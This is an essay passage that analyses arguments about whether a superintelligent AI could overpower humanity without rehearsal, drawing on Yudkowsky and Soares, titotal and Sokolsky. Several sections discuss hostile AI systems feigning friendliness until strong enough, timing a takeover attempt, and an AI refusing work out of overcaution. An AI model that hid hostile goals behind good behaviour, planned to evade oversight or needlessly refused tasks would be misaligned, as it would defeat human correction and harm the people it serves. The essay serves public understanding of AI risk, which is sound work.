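Correcting an error requires an instrument that shows it, a way to act on it, enough time, and an understanding of the machine. In 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using their landing craft as a lifeboat. *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the book's supplement, credits their return to the astronauts' skill and NASA's mastery of its own systems. Engineers can prepare for errors they can't foresee by making space probes adjustable from the ground, but no correction will help if an error leads straight to a state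 from which recovery is impossible.

Opponents can make corrections too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that much less intelligent controllers can cancel out a planner's influence if they react faster and the planner can't disable them. A plan that people are trying to stop therefore needs more room for error than one threatened only by natural events such as bad weather.

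### The incompetence gap

So far the task has stayed the same while the reasoner improved. But people who get better at something usually attempt harder things. Psychologists who design exams use a simple formula for the chance that someone of ability *a* will succeed at a task of difficulty *d*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

| Ability | Chance of success at a task of difficulty 5 | Chance of success at a task as difficult as the reasoner is able |
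|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 15 | 99.995% | 50% |

As a reasoner becomes more capable, it soon almost never fails if it sticks to the first task, but it still fails half the time if it always works at the edge of its ability.

Some writers on AI use the term "incompetence gap" for the range of tasks that a reasoner can attempt but can't yet do reliably. They argue that study can narrow the gap, but that it shifts to harder tasks as the reasoner improves and never disappears.

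*Contra EY* uses the history of computer chips to make a similar point. It quotes research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that chip density had grown at a steady rate since 1971 while the research effort behind it had risen 18-fold. Sokolsky expects an AI to need ever more effort too. The finding is good evidence that the next advance tends to be harder than the last, but someone who needs only a 1971 chip could now make one easily.

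A reasoner could avoid the gap by refusing tasks that it can't do reliably, but it would have to know which those are. Choosing between plans makes this harder. Suppose it considers 100 plans that each have a 50 per cent chance of working, and its estimates of those chances have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to have a 75 per cent chance, only because the reasoner overestimated that plan the most. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

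A reasoner that knows how large its errors usually are can correct for the curse by lowering its highest estimates. AI systems may be able to do this for familiar kinds of task. In Vivalt's study of economic experiments, most of the models estimated their own uncertainty fairly accurately. For an entirely new kind of task, a reasoner has no past estimates to show how large its errors usually are. It might then become very cautious and refuse some of the work people give it.

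### Wiles's proof

Some people expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to succeed. They reply that its errors on problems at the limit of its ability would matter little for easier goals. Their example is the British mathematician Andrew Wiles, who announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A colleague checking the proof found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

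Mistakes like this don't make people any less able to outwit chimpanzees. A superintelligence might likewise err in its most advanced physics but make very few mistakes on tasks that people find difficult. If overpowering humanity were one of its easier tasks, the incompetence gap would give people little protection.

Defenders of the incompetence gap accept much of this, and they don't claim that errors would make a superintelligence safe. A reasoner working on very powerful technology can make a catastrophic mistake even if it means no harm, and people may not understand the work well enough to notice in time. Wiles's error was harmless because it was on paper, where another mathematician could find it before anything depended on it. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to ask whether it might ignite the atmosphere, a question that less capable groups had never needed to ask.

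The two positions are compatible. Greater ability makes a reasoner more reliable at any fixed task, but it also lets the reasoner attempt more dangerous ones. The danger from its mistakes depends on which tasks it takes on and whether it can test its plans safely.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers can test a weak AI and correct what goes wrong, but once an AI could defeat humanity, a mistake in its goals might be permanent. Alignment methods therefore have to work on the first AI that powerful, although engineers could test them only on weaker ones.

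In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". He compares it with an early problem in neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid in each unit. When a network learns, a correction passes backwards through its layers, and each sigmoid multiplies it by at most a quarter. Ignoring the effect of the connections, less than a millionth of the correction remains after ten layers. A much simpler function, the ReLU, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It passes the correction on at full strength when x is positive. Yudkowsky fears that people will attempt alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids because they won't yet have found the simple methods that work.

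Researchers could use sigmoids for decades because a network that learned badly did little harm. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people often find robust methods late. It also shows why the amount of safe practice beforehand matters, and critics of the book expect plenty of it.

In an essay that S.K. reposted with critical comments, Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argues that the book gives no good reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world. If AI systems also pass through a long middle stage, people can find and correct problems, as they did while making language models more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold.

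A commenter on the *Non-review* replies that a gradual approach doesn't remove the problem. Even if AI systems improve slowly, one will eventually be able to take over with a likelihood of 95 per cent or more, and its situation will be significantly new. S.K. adds that an AI which knows it can't win may not try. A patient hostile AI would then behave much like a friendly one, so by Bayes' rule good behaviour would hardly change the odds that an AI is friendly.

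This is a serious objection to relying on good behaviour alone, but it assumes that hostile systems are consistently patient while they are weak. Practice with weaker systems could still reveal faults that an AI isn't hiding or can't hide, though it can't show directly how an AI will behave once it has nothing left to fear from people.

### Success without long experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need much less practice than people do. In the book's supplement, they accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for experiments, but argue that it would look for ways to shorten the wait. It could find the answer in existing data, as Ruthenis also argues, or replace one slow test with many quick, less reliable ones.

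If a quick test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 25 share a fault, as the quick tests of the heart drugs did, they may be no more accurate than one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and machines. The project shows that capable people can speed up experiments by much, but it still took 13 years and many experiments.

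### Whether a machine's errors would give warning

titotal and Sokolsky doubt that an AI could overpower humanity without practice. They think its failures, or the tests it needs, would give people a chance to notice and respond.

To show how a warning might arise, titotal simulated 1,000 hostile AI systems that each estimate how many years of preparation they need and act when that time has passed. They actually need 10 years, and their estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The most overconfident system acts first, typically after less than four years, and fails. People then learn of the danger while the better-prepared systems are still waiting. With only ten systems, the first usually acts after about seven and a half years, and with three it has a fair chance of being ready.

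Like the example of the inventor's 100 pumps, this result depends on the errors being independent. If all 1,000 systems were copies that made the same estimate, the first to act would be no more overconfident than the rest. A very cautious system might also wait until it was almost certain to win, but one that expected a stronger rival soon might act despite poor odds. The commenter on the *Non-review* grants this last point, and accepts that a system with a 10 per cent chance of winning might try early and so give a warning.

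Sokolsky relies on a different obstacle, an AI's dependence on human labour. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, factories and ships in several countries. An AI that needed computers and electricity would depend on far more labour, and he thinks replacing that labour with machines would take at least 30 years. If the AI acted too soon and failed, people would turn against every machine capable of running it.

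This would give people time, but Sokolsky doesn't expect them to use it well. In his forecast, an AI spends those decades on experiments that people believe will raise living standards. They mock those who warned of danger, and the AI eventually destroys them. People could see the experiments but wouldn't take them as a warning unless they had some way to recognise their purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a true superintelligence would give no warning, because it would not make the clumsy mistakes that would let people stop it. Less capable systems might cause a disaster first, but people could draw the wrong lesson. After a terrorist attack that used AI, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build a more capable AI for defence. A commenter on *Wizards and prophets of AI* also expects developers to treat a failed plot as a bug, patch it and carry on.

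To learn from a failure, people must understand what failed. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe had probably started it, and that the cabin's pure oxygen had made it worse. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that AI companies couldn't investigate their systems' failures in anything like this detail. By their account, companies retrain an AI until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

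Warnings are therefore more likely if there are many varied AI systems, some of them act too early, and people can tell what went wrong. titotal expects a serious failure to bring stricter rules, closer monitoring and more safety research, which would make the next attempt harder. Whether these defences are enough depends on whether they improve faster than the AI systems do.

### One standard for people and machines

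The book's two main claims are that people will probably fail at alignment because they can't rehearse it under real conditions, and that a superintelligence will probably overpower people, although it can't rehearse that either. These claims can look inconsistent. Jakub Kraus (Lawfare, 2025) lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions the book leaves open.

| Question | People aligning a superintelligence | A hostile superintelligence |
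|---|---|---|
| Can it rehearse the whole task? | No, because a failed rehearsal could be fatal | No, because a failed rehearsal could lead people to shut it down |
| What do earlier records cover? | Weaker AI systems, which may behave differently | A great deal of human behaviour, but no response to an attempt of this kind |
| Who might resist? | The AI, if its goals are already wrong | People, and perhaps other AI systems |
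| How much room is there for error? | Much with weak systems, little with one that could win | Little while people can stop it, more as it gains power |

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence would be far more capable than the people trying to align it, and so would make fewer mistakes with the same amount of evidence. That is a fair reason to expect different results, but greater ability can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as how governments would react to an unprecedented threat. Lack of rehearsal must therefore count against both plans, though not necessarily equally.

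Their critics need to be consistent too. If the world is too complex for an AI to plan a takeover without mistakes, it may also be too complex for people to plan a reliable defence. They can reply that people don't need to be right the first time, because people can practise on weaker systems. This is reasonable as long as the mistakes stay small and people learn from them. titotal forecasts that people would respond to a warning with effective rules, but this is itself a prediction about how a society will behave in a new situation. Sokolsky doesn't rely on such a response, since he expects the AI to win in the end.

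The arithmetic of steps and attempts also applies to both sides. If people build 50 superintelligences, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 60 per cent. If they build 50 copies of one such system, the copies are probably all safe or all unsafe, and the chance that all are safe is close to 99 per cent. Shared mistakes therefore help someone who needs every attempt to succeed, although they hurt someone who needs only one success. The drawback is that if one copy is unsafe, the rest probably are too, whereas in a varied group the safe systems might be able to stop the unsafe ones.

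A superintelligence that wanted to build an even more capable successor would have its own alignment problem. It couldn't fully predict the successor by simulating it, because an exact simulation would amount to building it. Some people who expect a superintelligence to make almost no mistakes think it would recognise this and spend a very long time planning, since a delay of a thousand years would matter little to it. If that would be wise for a superintelligence, it is hard to see why people, who make more mistakes, should take less care when building an AI more capable than themselves.
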